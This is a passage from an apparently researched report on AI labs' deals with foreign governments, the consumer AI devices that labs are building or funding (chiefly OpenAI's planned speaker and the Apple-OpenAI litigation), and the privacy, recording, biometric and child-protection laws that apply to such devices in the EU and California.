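1. *Countries must choose between democratic and authoritarian AI.* OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in May 2025 that there was "a window" in which to get much of the world building on the democratic kind. But Singapore uses American and Chinese models together, and any government can download an open-weight model, so the choice is less stark than he suggests.
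2. *American AI protects democratic principles.* A model can support one of these, people's freedom to direct AI, by following its user's wishes. It can't stop a ministry from using the answers to amass control.
3. *Countries that adopt American AI will therefore use it more democratically.* This is the weakest claim. A tool that finds missing certificates in import applications could also find critical remarks in private letters, and the government decides which documents to give it.
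4. *Close work with Washington is the best way to spread democratic AI.* American pressure did persuade the UAE to reduce its Chinese ties. But that affects who supplies the UAE and has little bearing on how it treats its residents. Biddle also argues that American agencies already use AI for much of what Anthropic condemns in China.

There is no public evidence that the UAE has used OpenAI's models to watch dissidents. There is stronger evidence of censorship, because of the adapted version of ChatGPT. Another objection is that the agreements lack legitimacy, because UAE residents cannot vote out the rulers who signed them. The word "democratic" helps those rulers present the deals as something their people chose.

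Altman has made an argument about democracy that would count against some of OpenAI's own deals. During the Pentagon dispute, he said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms, which Fortune (2026) took as an indirect attack on Anthropic. If he meant that companies should respect the decisions of elected governments, the argument is a serious one for deferring to the US government, but it gives a lab no reason to defer to a monarchy.

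Supporters of these deals argue, among other things, that a lab working inside a country can refuse particular requests and give ordinary people a useful source of information. This would be more persuasive if a lab could point to a request from a Gulf government that it had refused. The work on a censored version suggests that governments can also influence labs.

Another reply is that China would take the business. This is fairly convincing for software, because a ministry that OpenAI refused to help with censorship could probably build something adequate from a Chinese open-weight model. It is much weaker for data centres, because China is short of advanced chips. A lab therefore has more power to insist on conditions when it negotiates a large site than when it sells a chatbot, so the site negotiations are a sensible time to settle the rules on surveillance and censorship.

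### Who enforces a usage policy?

Supporters also point to usage policies, which list what a lab's customers may not do with its models. A government normally accepts the policy when it buys the service, so a memorandum without a purchase doesn't bind it to the policy. If the government breaks the rules, the lab can object, restrict the service or end the contract. People the government has spied on usually can't enforce the policy, because they aren't parties to the contract.

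The lab has to check how a government uses its model, and sovereign partnerships make this difficult. Suppose an interior ministry uses a model to summarise messages from the public. The lab would need to see some of the ministry's requests to learn whether the ministry is also building files on protesters. But the ministry may have chosen a local data centre to keep those requests away from a foreign company. A contract that protects more of the ministry's data from the lab therefore makes misuse harder for the lab to detect. An independent auditor with access to the records could help, though probably only in a country where the auditor could safely publish critical findings.

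A lab can also suffer for holding a powerful customer to its terms. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed other labs this risk, even in a country where Anthropic could win in court. OpenAI would have much less protection in a dispute with the government of Abu Dhabi.

### OpenAI's security promises

OpenAI's security paper for its country programme is mostly about preventing theft of the technology and reassuring American officials. It has little to do with protecting a partner country's citizens from their government. One of its stated principles is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in the United States, so partners will probably not host OpenAI's best facilities.

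OpenAI promises several layers of protection for its models. "Hardware-backed" security uses chip features, for example to keep weights encrypted until approved software loads them. Under a "zero-trust" design, every person and program has to prove its identity at each step, even inside the building. A technician in Abu Dhabi who got past the guards would still have trouble copying a model. OpenAI also promises to invest in defenses against insider threats, supply-chain tampering and advanced cyberattacks.

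OpenAI must directly approve any person or organisation that gets access to its models or internal systems. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the Abu Dhabi cluster, so they can probably apply this rule to the staff, including any from G42. It is less clear what they could do if the state that controls the site sent in its own people.

OpenAI will assess the risks each time it deploys a new model, based on its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for judging severe risks. It accepts that some models may be too dangerous to deploy in some locations. A partner government could therefore pay for a data centre and later learn that OpenAI won't deploy its newest model there.

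| Commitment | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|
| Protect model weights | Only through an independent audit, which OpenAI doesn't promise |
| Approve and monitor everyone with access | No, unless OpenAI opens its records |
| Assess risks before each deployment | Only if OpenAI publishes the assessment |
| Work with US export officials | Partly, since the rules are public but licence applications are confidential |
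| Have partner countries invest in Stargate's US sites | Partly, through company accounts and announcements |

OpenAI has good reason to keep some details of its defences secret, since a full description would help thieves. It could still let an outside firm test a site and publish whether the site passed. The host government could make this a condition of the deal. It would also benefit from the test, because it could lose access to future American chips if a theft occurred on its territory.

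### Oversight of the most dangerous models

Most partner governments gain no right to test a new model or to be told about accidents involving one. Britain has come closest, but its arrangement with OpenAI is voluntary, and the US government has wanted to review new models first. Nothing comparable appears in published accounts of the deals with Chile, Singapore and the UAE. Governments could reasonably ask for prompt notice of serious incidents involving any model their public services use. This would be a very small burden on a lab, and Chile could still include it in a purchase contract.

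Spreading compute abroad might also make it harder to slow AI development by agreement. The United States and China have about 90% of the world's compute, on CSET's estimates, so an agreement between the two to limit the largest training runs would for now cover nearly all of it. The Gulf's plans could change this. Abu Dhabi plans 5 gigawatts, Saudi Arabia plans 6, and Qatar's chips would need roughly 0.65. Together that is more than twelve times the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

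However, none of that Gulf capacity was in service by early December, and many of the sites would have American operators who have to follow American orders. Money is probably a greater obstacle to a slowdown than geography. MGX would lose part of its $20 billion gain if a slowdown hurt Anthropic's shares, and host countries would have expensive data centres partly idle. The US government would have a similar financial interest if it accepted OpenAI's shares.

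These projects may give more states a say over frontier AI, but only a crude one. A host can threaten to cut a site's power or block its expansion, but it can't use those threats wisely without information about the models running there. This influence also goes to countries with money and spare electricity, so Abu Dhabi gets far more of it than Chile, although Chile's voters can hold their government to account.

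### What the public can find out

The British government published its memorandum with OpenAI, so anyone can see that it commits neither side to much. Chile's memorandum has confidentiality provisions and became known mainly because a newspaper obtained the text. Abu Dhabi announced its four agreements through the state news agency but did not publish the contracts, and the UAE has no opposition parties that could ask for them.

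Freedom-of-information laws are of limited help because they usually let a ministry withhold commercial secrets, and a supplier can cite a confidentiality clause to argue for that exemption. Procurement law requires a ministry to explain a purchase, but the months of free advice and joint planning before a tender may not count as a purchase. Governments could close much of this gap by publishing each memorandum on the day they sign it, with a record of later meetings and of any shares that state funds hold in the supplier.

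Stock-market rules now require disclosure of some information that governments don't reveal. Anthropic had to file a description of its voting structure and main risks before it could sell shares to the public, and investors can sue if such a filing misleads them. But American rules generally require a company to name only shareholders with more than 5%, so a state fund with a smaller stake may not be named. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027 at the earliest.

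## What consumer devices are the labs making or funding?

OpenAI is the only independent frontier lab known to be developing a range of consumer devices. So far it sells only one, a keyboard for programmers. Its first device for ordinary households is expected to be a speaker in 2027, and most public information about it comes from leaks. A lawsuit by Apple could still delay the speaker. Meta began selling a similar device in December 2026.

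### What OpenAI bought with io

OpenAI bought io with its own shares. The $6.5 billion price included a stake of about 23% that OpenAI already held, so OpenAI issued roughly $5 billion in new shares for the rest. io had about 55 staff, which puts the price at more than $100 million per employee. It had nothing on sale, so OpenAI was clearly paying for a future product and for Jony Ive's reputation.

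Ive didn't become an OpenAI employee. His design firm, LoveFrom, leads the design of OpenAI's products, including its software, but can still work for other clients. The engineers who came from io work inside OpenAI under Tang Tan, its chief hardware officer, who used to design products at Apple.

OpenAI has also funded other companies' hardware. Its start-up fund led a 2023 investment in 1X, a robotics company that later took orders for a $20,000 household robot. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, Sam Altman's brain-computer interface company, which is much further from selling a product.

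### What is confirmed about the speaker?

OpenAI has confirmed very little about its devices. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in a July 2026 interview that the company was working on a "family of devices" that were "coming soon", according to *Not just one* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI mentioned the family of devices again in an October court filing. In an earlier trademark case, it told a court that it wouldn't ship its first device before the end of February 2027 and wouldn't use the name io.

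The rest comes from unnamed sources. Many outlets have described the speaker, but nearly all were repeating Bloomberg, so their agreement adds little. The Information's February report is more useful because it described a speaker with a camera five months before Bloomberg did.

| Detail | Where it comes from | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than one device is in development | Confirmed by OpenAI | Gangwar |
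| Speaker with a camera, planned for 2027 | The Information and Bloomberg | MacRumors; Constantin |
| No screen, a battery, parts that move on their own | Bloomberg | Constantin |
| Doughnut shape, price above $300 | Bloomberg | TechSpot |
| A lamp, and perhaps glasses, to follow | The Information | MacRumors |

The speaker's price is less certain than the table suggests, since The Information's sources expected $200 to $300. The schedule has also shifted slightly. In July, Horne (2026) relayed in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* that OpenAI planned to unveil the speaker in 2026 and release it in 2027. By early December there was no sign of an unveiling.

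The main news since August concerns the software. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光* (2026), Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported on 6 December that OpenAI is building the speaker around Dots, its personal agents. A Dot can read its user's email and calendar if the user agrees, operate websites, and buy things with money the user has put under ChatGPT's control. This makes the product more ambitious than a speaker that answers questions, but it also makes errors more expensive, because a Dot that misheard an order for two boxes of nappies could buy ten.

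### How an AI speaker works

OpenAI hasn't published its speaker's design, but speakers of this kind mostly work the same way. For example, a cook might hold up a jar and ask the speaker whether a guest with a nut allergy can eat the sauce.

The speaker has to detect when somebody is talking to it. Several microphones pick up the sound, and a chip compares their signals to separate the voice from the extractor fan. A very small model on the device listens for a wake word, keeping only the last few seconds of sound and constantly overwriting them. When it detects the word, it wakes the main processor. Meta's new gadget has a button on its side instead, which avoids mishearing, but the cook would need a free hand to press it. A camera could also detect when somebody is looking at the speaker, which is more natural but requires the camera to be on.

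The device then sends the question and a picture of the jar to a data centre, since no frontier model fits in a small speaker. The model there reads the label, works out an answer and sends back speech. If the cook asks for a safe alternative from the supermarket, the model also has to operate a website from the data centre. A more powerful chip could let the speaker handle timers or light switches by itself, but it would cost more and use more electricity.

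Memory mostly sits in the data centre too. The model's weights don't change when the cook mentions the guest's allergy. The service saves a note, and its software finds that note and adds it to the model's instructions when the subject comes up again. MacRumors says OpenAI designed the speaker to learn about its users and their surroundings, so it would presumably write many such notes without being asked. A shared kitchen makes this awkward, because the speaker must work out whose calendar to open and which secrets to keep from the rest of the family. (Privacy law, covered in the next section, limits some of this.)

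Battery life limits how much the speaker can observe. Assume it has a 20 watt-hour battery, a little larger than a phone's, and uses 0.05 watts to listen for a wake word and 3 watts to send live video.

- 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 hours, or more than two weeks of listening
- 20 ÷ 3 = less than 7 hours of video

These figures are invented, but the gap between them is realistic. A speaker that usually sits on a charger can monitor its surroundings far more than one that people carry from room to room.

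Delay is harder to avoid. People in conversation usually reply within about a fifth of a second. A smart speaker might have to wait half a second to confirm that its user has finished talking, and then needs perhaps another half-second for the network and the model. A one-second pause is tolerable after a cooking question but irritating in a chat. Moving parts might help, since a small movement could show that the speaker has heard the user.

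The lab also pays for every answer after the sale. If an answer costs 0.2 cents and a household asks 50 questions a day, that is 10 cents a day, or about $37 a year. Processing images from a camera would cost much more. A camera that sent one picture every ten seconds for 16 hours a day would send 5,760 pictures daily, and at 0.02 cents each they would cost about $420 a year, more than the reported price of the device. Prices for running models fall quickly, so actual costs may be lower. Even so, a speaker that offers help unprompted will probably need to discard most of what its camera captures before sending anything.

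### What do Apple and OpenAI accuse each other of?

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026 in the federal court for northern California. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint names OpenAI, io Products, Tan and an engineer, Chang Liu. Tan and Liu both used to work for Apple, and Apple says that OpenAI has hired about 400 former Apple employees.

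Changing jobs is legal, so Apple's case depends on what people took or revealed. Tan allegedly asked Apple employees to bring design files and prototypes to job interviews, according to Fortune (2026). One employee remarked that he "didn't even know we could take those from the office". DW reports that one of the two men allegedly kept an Apple laptop and used a login bug to download dozens of confidential hardware files. Apple is suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law against taking or using a company's secrets, and for breach of the men's contracts.

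OpenAI denies all the allegations. When it asked the judge to dismiss the case in August, it argued that Tan had followed normal recruiting practice and that the worker accused of theft was trying to help a former colleague at Apple, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. It also published emails and said that Apple's lawyers had written to the wrong person after confusing two Asian surnames. Even if true, this has no bearing on whether anyone took the files.

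On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple interview guides and copies of devices that OpenAI had already collected as evidence. He refused, for now, Apple's request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). The request suggests that Apple thinks its secrets went into that research. A portable speaker depends heavily on its battery and power management, so a finding against OpenAI in those areas could directly affect the product.

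The experts disagree about Liu's devices, but both of their findings could be true. Apple's expert concluded that Liu used a secret Apple file in March 2026. The opposing expert found no evidence that he had used such a file with an AI platform.

Apple has also sought a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI from using Apple's information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). But he called inspecting every device that might hold Apple's secrets a "huge ask". Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]* reports that OpenAI agreed the same day not to use the disputed secrets and to copy 14 employees' devices as evidence. By late November, Apple was saying that a court had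 already ordered OpenAI to stop using its information. These developments do not establish whether OpenAI stole anything.

OpenAI's 81-page countersuit of 27 November makes 12 claims against Apple, according to Pritchard (2026) in *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud*. In an accusation that mirrors one of Apple's, OpenAI says an engineer who returned to Apple sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. Apple replied in October that it had looked for OpenAI's information and found none. OpenAI also accuses Apple of pressing suppliers not to work with OpenAI, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026).

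If that claim about suppliers is true, it may threaten the launch more than the injunction does. An order not to use Apple's secrets would have little effect if, as OpenAI insists, the speaker contains none. If it does, engineers would have to redesign and retest the affected part, which could take months. But OpenAI can't make its first mass-market device without factories and component makers, and many of the best ones presumably rely on Apple's orders.

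Paolo Pescatore, an analyst at PP Foresight, told GDN Online that the suit could delay OpenAI's hardware even if Apple never proves its claims. That is plausible, since Tan has had to prepare for questioning under oath while running the project, but no delay is visible yet. In February, months before the suit, The Information reported a planned 2027 release, and Bloomberg still expected one in December.

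### Meta, Google and Amazon

Meta already sells a rival to the speaker. The Muse Charm is a $299 pocket device for Muse, Meta's personal agent, and at launch customers had to order it through the agent (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*). It has a 2-inch screen, two cameras, a 5G connection and up to 24 hours of battery life (GadgetBond, 2026, *Meta launches Muse Charm, a $299 pocket AI companion*). Users mostly interact with it by pressing its button and talking.

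The 5G connection lets the Charm reach Meta's servers without going through an iPhone, but owners have to pay for service after the first year, which Meta covers. Meta hasn't published sales figures, which would mean little after only a few days. Existing Muse users are a large group of potential buyers. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). If one in a hundred of them bought a Charm, Meta would sell about 100,000.

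Glasses are a much better-tested product. EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that makes them with Meta, said it sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, over three times as many as in the previous two years together. Buyers can use them as sunglasses or prescription glasses even if they ignore the assistant, an advantage that neither the Charm nor OpenAI's speaker has. But most of Meta's glasses need a phone nearby, so Apple and Google still have some control over how well they work.

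Google has the broadest position. It has been developing glasses with Samsung and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster. In October 2025 it announced a home speaker designed for its Gemini models, priced at $100, a third of the price reported for OpenAI's speaker. Google doesn't usually publish unit sales, so it's hard to say how well its home devices sell.

Amazon would be OpenAI's most direct competitor in the kitchen. It said in February 2025 that people had more than 600 million Alexa devices, and it offers the newer Alexa+ assistant to Prime members at no extra charge. A household with an Echo speaker already has a microphone in the kitchen and an assistant that can order from a shop. OpenAI's device would have to be good enough to persuade that household to spend another $300. Amazon also bought a wearables company in 2025, Bee, whose wristband records and summarises conversations.

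### Anthropic, xAI and Mistral

Anthropic, xAI and Mistral don't appear to sell consumer devices of their own, but they supply companies that do. Anthropic's Claude is one of the models behind Alexa+, Amazon's assistant for smart speakers and other devices. xAI's Grok has been available in Tesla cars since 2025, helped by Elon Musk running both companies. Mistral has worked on an in-car assistant with the carmaker Stellantis.

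Supplying a model is far cheaper than building a device, but the device maker can later choose a different model. Apple has included ChatGPT in its software since 2024, but in January 2026 it chose Google's Gemini as the basis for its new Siri. Amazon could likewise move more of Alexa+ to its own models, though its large investment in Anthropic gives it a reason not to.

### What went wrong with the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1?

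Two start-ups tried to sell AI devices in 2024, and both disappointed their buyers. Humane, founded by two former Apple employees and backed by Altman, made a badge that people wore on their clothes. It had a camera, answered spoken questions and projected text onto the wearer's palm. Humane presented it as a way to spend less time on a phone. It cost $699 plus $24 a month, and reviewers found it slow, hot and often wrong.

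The Rabbit R1, a bright orange gadget with a small screen, cost $199 and needed no subscription. Rabbit promised a "large action model" that would operate apps for the owner. At launch it worked with only four services, including Uber and Spotify, and was unreliable with those.

| Device | Price | Known sales | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humane AI Pin | $699 plus $24 a month | About 10,000 by mid-2024, against a target of 100,000 | Discontinued in February 2025 |
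| Rabbit R1 | $199 | More than 100,000 | Few buyers used it daily |
| Meta's AI glasses | Varies by model | More than 7 million in 2025 | Range still growing |
| Muse Charm | $299 | None published | On sale since December 2026 |
| OpenAI's speaker | Above $300, reportedly | – | Expected in 2027 |

Price explains some of the difference between the two start-ups, but Rabbit's low price wasn't enough to keep people using the R1. Press reports in September 2024 put its daily users at around 5,000, or about one buyer in twenty. Most buyers evidently liked the idea enough to spend $199 but went back to using their phones.

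Some of the causes have since weakened. The models of 2024 couldn't operate websites reliably, but agents now make bookings, buy things and send email for paying customers. The R1's main promise is roughly what Dots and Muse offer today. Answers also come faster, and a speaker that can stay on a charger should have less trouble with heat and short battery life than a badge did.

OpenAI's speaker still has to compete with phones. Almost everyone who might buy it owns a phone that runs ChatGPT, has a good camera and a screen, and that they already charge regularly. The speaker has to be clearly better at something, such as helping when the owner's hands are wet or noticing things without being asked. Noticing things requires the camera, which is also the feature many people will like least.

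Buyers also depend on the maker's servers. HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million in February 2025 and hired many of its staff, but didn't keep the service going. On 28 February, less than a year after the first deliveries, the pins stopped making calls and answering questions, and most owners got no refund. OpenAI is far less likely to disappear than Humane, but it could still drop a product that sold badly, and a $300 speaker with no screen would be useless without its service.

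## Which rules govern an AI device that listens and watches?

Laws on privacy, secret recording, product security and children all apply to a speaker with a camera like the one OpenAI is planning, but no single law covers everything it does. Together they protect the owner fairly well, because the owner has an account, a contract and a settings menu. Guests have none of these, and they can't use most of their rights if they don't know the device is recording.

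### One dinner, seven steps

Suppose Anna invites her friend Maria and Maria's eight-year-old son to dinner. An AI speaker with a camera is on the table. Maria mentions that she has diabetes, and her son asks the speaker how long a blue whale is. The speaker sends audio and some pictures to the lab that made it, and the lab saves a note about Maria's diet for her next visit.

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). California has its own Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), and the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers children throughout the United States.

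| Step | Dinner in the EU | Dinner in California |
|---|---|---|
| Recording Maria | National criminal law for Anna, GDPR for the lab | Everyone in a confidential conversation must consent |
| Telling her | GDPR duty to inform | CCPA notice when a business collects data |
| Recognising her voice or face | Usually explicit consent | CCPA right to limit some uses |
| Her son's data | Parent's consent below 13 to 16, depending on the country, where the lab relies on consent | Parent's consent below 13, if COPPA applies |
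| Storing the recording | Only as long as necessary | Stated retention period and a right to delete |
| Training a model on it | A legal ground for this specific use | No general need for consent |
| Giving it to the police | National law and EU rules on cross-border evidence | Usually a warrant |

### Who is responsible for the recording?

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that this exemption covers sharing a video with a friend but not posting it publicly. Anna is therefore probably exempt if she keeps the recording to herself. She could still break other laws. In Germany, for example, recording someone's private speech without permission is a crime.

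The exemption doesn't cover the lab. The EDPB considers an AI provider responsible when the provider analyses a picture that includes other people to answer a user's question. Only Anna has accepted the lab's terms, but the lab still needs a legal ground for handling Maria's words. Her diabetes makes this harder, because the GDPR has stricter rules for health data.

California's rule is simpler. According to the legal-information site Recording Law, section 632 of the state's penal code makes it a crime to intentionally record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. Maria's remark would probably count as confidential unless she knew the speaker was recording, so Anna could avoid most of the problem by telling her. Section 632 doesn't cover video without sound.

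The word "intentionally" leaves a gap, since a speaker that wrongly detects its wake word may record a conversation nobody meant to record. Apple and Google have paid to settle class actions over accidental recordings by their assistants, without admitting wrongdoing.

### Can the lab leave the warning to Anna?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says companies shouldn't rely on users to meet the companies' own duty to inform other people. Its chair, Anu Talus, suggested bright lights, sounds, phone notifications or distinctive designs, and said in the EDPB's announcement that warnings must be "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date". The statement is about glasses and isn't binding, but its reasoning applies equally to a speaker. A speaker that can detect a new voice could announce that it is listening, though some owners would find that irritating.

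Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required companies to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. This notice helps Maria's son, who spoke to the speaker, but not Maria, who was only talking to Anna.

### Recognising voices and faces

To keep Anna's calendar from her guests, the speaker has to tell her voice from theirs. It might do this by storing a *voiceprint*, a numerical description of her voice, and comparing every voice it hears with that. The GDPR generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people without their explicit consent. Even to work out only that Maria isn't Anna, the speaker may have to analyse Maria's voice in a way that needs her consent.

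Illinois has the American law that labs should worry about most. A company must get a person's written permission before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of their face, and people can sue for $1,000 if it negligently fails to, or $5,000 if it does so recklessly or on purpose. Suppose 50,000 Illinois households own the speaker and each has ten different guests a year. If a court decided that the speaker had collected all their voiceprints, the lab could owe:

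- 50,000 × 10 × $1,000 = $500 million

The household numbers are invented, but they show why a lab might switch off voice recognition in Illinois. Texas has a similar law, but only its attorney general can enforce it. California treats biometric data as sensitive and lets people limit some uses of it. That protection is much weaker because Maria would have to act first.

The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover homes, so a smart speaker in Maria's home could legally try to infer from her voice whether she was upset, provided it met the Act's other requirements and the GDPR's.

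### A child's question

COPPA applies to services aimed at children under 13 and to services that know they are collecting a child's data. A family speaker may not be aimed at children, so the lab's duties could depend on whether it knows that Maria's son is eight. If he tells the speaker his age, the lab will find it hard to deny knowing.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, allows a company to collect a child's voice without a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's question and then deletes it immediately. The company can't collect other personal information at the same time. A picture of the child would count as personal information, so a lab that adds a camera to its speaker could lose this exception.

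Amendments that companies had to follow by April 2026 also require separate parental consent before a company gives a child's data to another company for AI training. A lab that makes its own device already has the data, so it avoids this requirement. It would still need a parent's consent for its own training, and Anna can't give that consent because she isn't the boy's mother.

### Storage and deletion

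Maria can ask the lab to delete what it holds about her, but she has no account and the recording is filed under Anna's. To find it, the lab might have to search for Maria's voice, which would mean creating biometric data she probably doesn't want it to have. The lab would do better to delete guests' recordings automatically.

Even owners can find deletion difficult. Hamburg's privacy regulator examined Ray-Ban Meta glasses in a report described in PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026). An owner who deleted a chat with the assistant still had to delete the same request from a voice log in another menu. Withdrawing permission to store recordings stopped new ones from being saved but didn't delete the old ones.

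Human review of recordings is another risk. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Smart glasses* (2026) describes a California class action accusing Meta of not telling customers that contractors watch videos from its glasses. Some contractors reportedly saw nudity and people using the toilet.

### Could Maria's words train a model?

A lab in Europe could ask Maria for consent or rely on *legitimate interest*, which allows a company to use data without consent if its interest outweighs the person's. Hamburg's regulator concluded that neither would normally work for bystanders recorded by Meta's glasses. Bystanders usually don't know their data is used for training, so they can't consent. They also have no relationship with Meta and no realistic chance to object before it has the data.

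In May 2025, a Cologne court allowed Meta to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Unlike Maria, who made her remark at dinner, those users had chosen to publish what they said, and Meta had told them about the training and let them opt out.

Hamburg's regulator also thinks a wearer who leaves training switched on loses the household exemption and becomes jointly responsible with Meta. Training is on by default for European users, so many wearers may have become jointly responsible without knowing it. If a court applied the same reasoning to speakers, Anna could be liable because of a setting she had never opened.

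The EDPB was slightly less categorical than Hamburg, saying that a legitimate interest in training would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*). But the law may soon favour the labs more. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the EU's national governments backed changes that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a ground for AI training. They also removed an unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed. The changes aren't law yet, and the lab would presumably still have to weigh its interests against Maria's.

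California doesn't generally require a legal ground for each use of data. A lab there has to disclose what it does with data, and since January 2026 AI developers have also had to publish a summary of their training data, but neither requirement lets Maria stop a lab from using her data.

### Can the police get the recording?

Californian police usually need a warrant to obtain a recording from the lab. In the EU, national law determines when police can request a recording. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have also been able to order a company in another to hand over evidence directly, normally within ten days. If the lab is American, the CLOUD Act could let American police obtain a recording of a dinner in Hamburg.

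Prosecutors in Arkansas sought recordings from an Amazon Echo speaker after a man died in its owner's home in 2015. Amazon resisted until the owner, who was the suspect, agreed to release them in 2017. Such requests will probably become more common if speakers record more than commands. A lab can best protect users from them by not keeping the recordings.

### Security updates

A hacker who took over the speaker could listen to conversations at home. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. From December 2027, they must also design products securely and normally provide security updates for at least five years. OpenAI could release its speaker before then, but any units it first supplies to the EU market after the December 2027 rules take effect would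 have to comply with them.

California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020, a much vaguer standard. Neither law forces a maker to keep its AI service running, so neither would have protected the owners of Humane's badge when the company shut it down.

### When does a speaker become a companion?

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexual content. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

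The law exempts ordinary voice-controlled speakers, but only if they neither maintain a relationship with the user over several conversations nor produce responses likely to cause an emotional reaction. A speaker that sets timers would be exempt, but one that remembers Maria's diet and asks Anna how she is feeling probably wouldn't be. The memory that makes OpenAI's product more useful than an older speaker could therefore bring it under the law.

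New York also requires companion services to detect suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are talking to a machine. The EU has no equivalent law, but the AI Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit a child's age in ways that cause significant harm. A violation is hard to prove, since a lonely person may become dependent on a device that never tries to manipulate them.

### What have regulators and courts done?

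American authorities and private plaintiffs have won large sums over voice assistants, home cameras and face recognition.

| Date | Who acted | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | FTC and Justice Department | Amazon's Alexa | $25 million penalty for keeping children's recordings and mishandling deletion requests |
| May 2023 | FTC | Amazon's Ring cameras | $5.8 million settlement after staff watched customers' private videos |
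| July 2024 | Texas attorney general | Facebook's face recognition | $1.4 billion settlement |
| 2025 | Users in a class action | Apple's Siri | $95 million settlement |
| January 2026 | Users in a class action | Google Assistant | $68 million settlement |

The Texas settlement is about 56 times the $25 million Alexa penalty. That penalty is too small to affect how a company of Amazon's size designs a major product, although the FTC also ordered Amazon to delete some of the data. A biometric case could be expensive enough to change a lab's plans.

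European regulators have mostly investigated and given advice. In 2019, Hamburg's privacy regulator opened proceedings over Google's use of people to review Assistant recordings, and Google paused the practice in the EU. German authorities disagree about camera glasses. Germany bans everyday objects designed for secret recording, but in August 2026 its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, decided that the ban doesn't cover Meta's glasses because people can see the recording light, according to *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026). Two weeks later, Hamburg's privacy regulator said that wearers may "generally" not record people beyond close family and friends, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026).

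Pressure over AI camera glasses grew in November. The Dutch privacy authority examined six models and advised consumers against buying such glasses for general use for now, Soares reports. Dutch campaigners asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expect a ruling by 24 December. Germany's consumer federation sued EssilorLuxottica in Berlin, arguing that the company doesn't adequately warn buyers that using the glasses could break privacy law, and said it would also take action against Meta, according to Geo News' *Meta, Ray-Ban face lawsuit in Germany over smart glasses* (2026).

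No European fine over the glasses has been publicly reported so far. One likely reason is that Ireland's regulator leads most GDPR cases against Meta, whose European headquarters is in Dublin, so Hamburg's regulator can criticise the glasses more easily than punish Meta. Ireland's regulator would probably also lead cases over OpenAI's speaker, since OpenAI runs its European business from Dublin too.

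Two Democratic U.S. senators have opened an inquiry into whether Meta trains AI on sensitive images from its glasses without consent, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*.

### Do people notice that a device is recording?

Meta's glasses have a white light that comes on when they take photos or videos. The Bundesnetzagentur tested several models in different lighting and found the signal clear from up to five metres away, but it hasn't published its test records. Hamburg's investigators found the light practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. On the second-generation glasses, the light didn't come on when a wearer asked the assistant about the surroundings.

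The German campaign group HateAid found that 61% of adults didn't recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65% couldn't confidently tell the glasses from ordinary ones (Soares). HateAid isn't neutral, since it wants a sales ban. Its result is still compatible with the Bundesnetzagentur's, because a stranger may not know what the light means even if an inspector looking for it can see it.

An older experiment more closely resembles the dinner. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff et al., 2015) tested whether people noticed the light beside a laptop's webcam. It found that 45% noticed the light while working on the computer, but only 5% did when they sat in front of it and worked on paper. Maria would be looking at Anna and her food, so she would probably miss a small light on the speaker too.

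Owners also misunderstand devices they use every day. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin et al., 2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon or Google speakers. Almost half didn't know that the company permanently stored their recordings. So even if Anna wants to tell Maria what happens to the conversation, she may not know.

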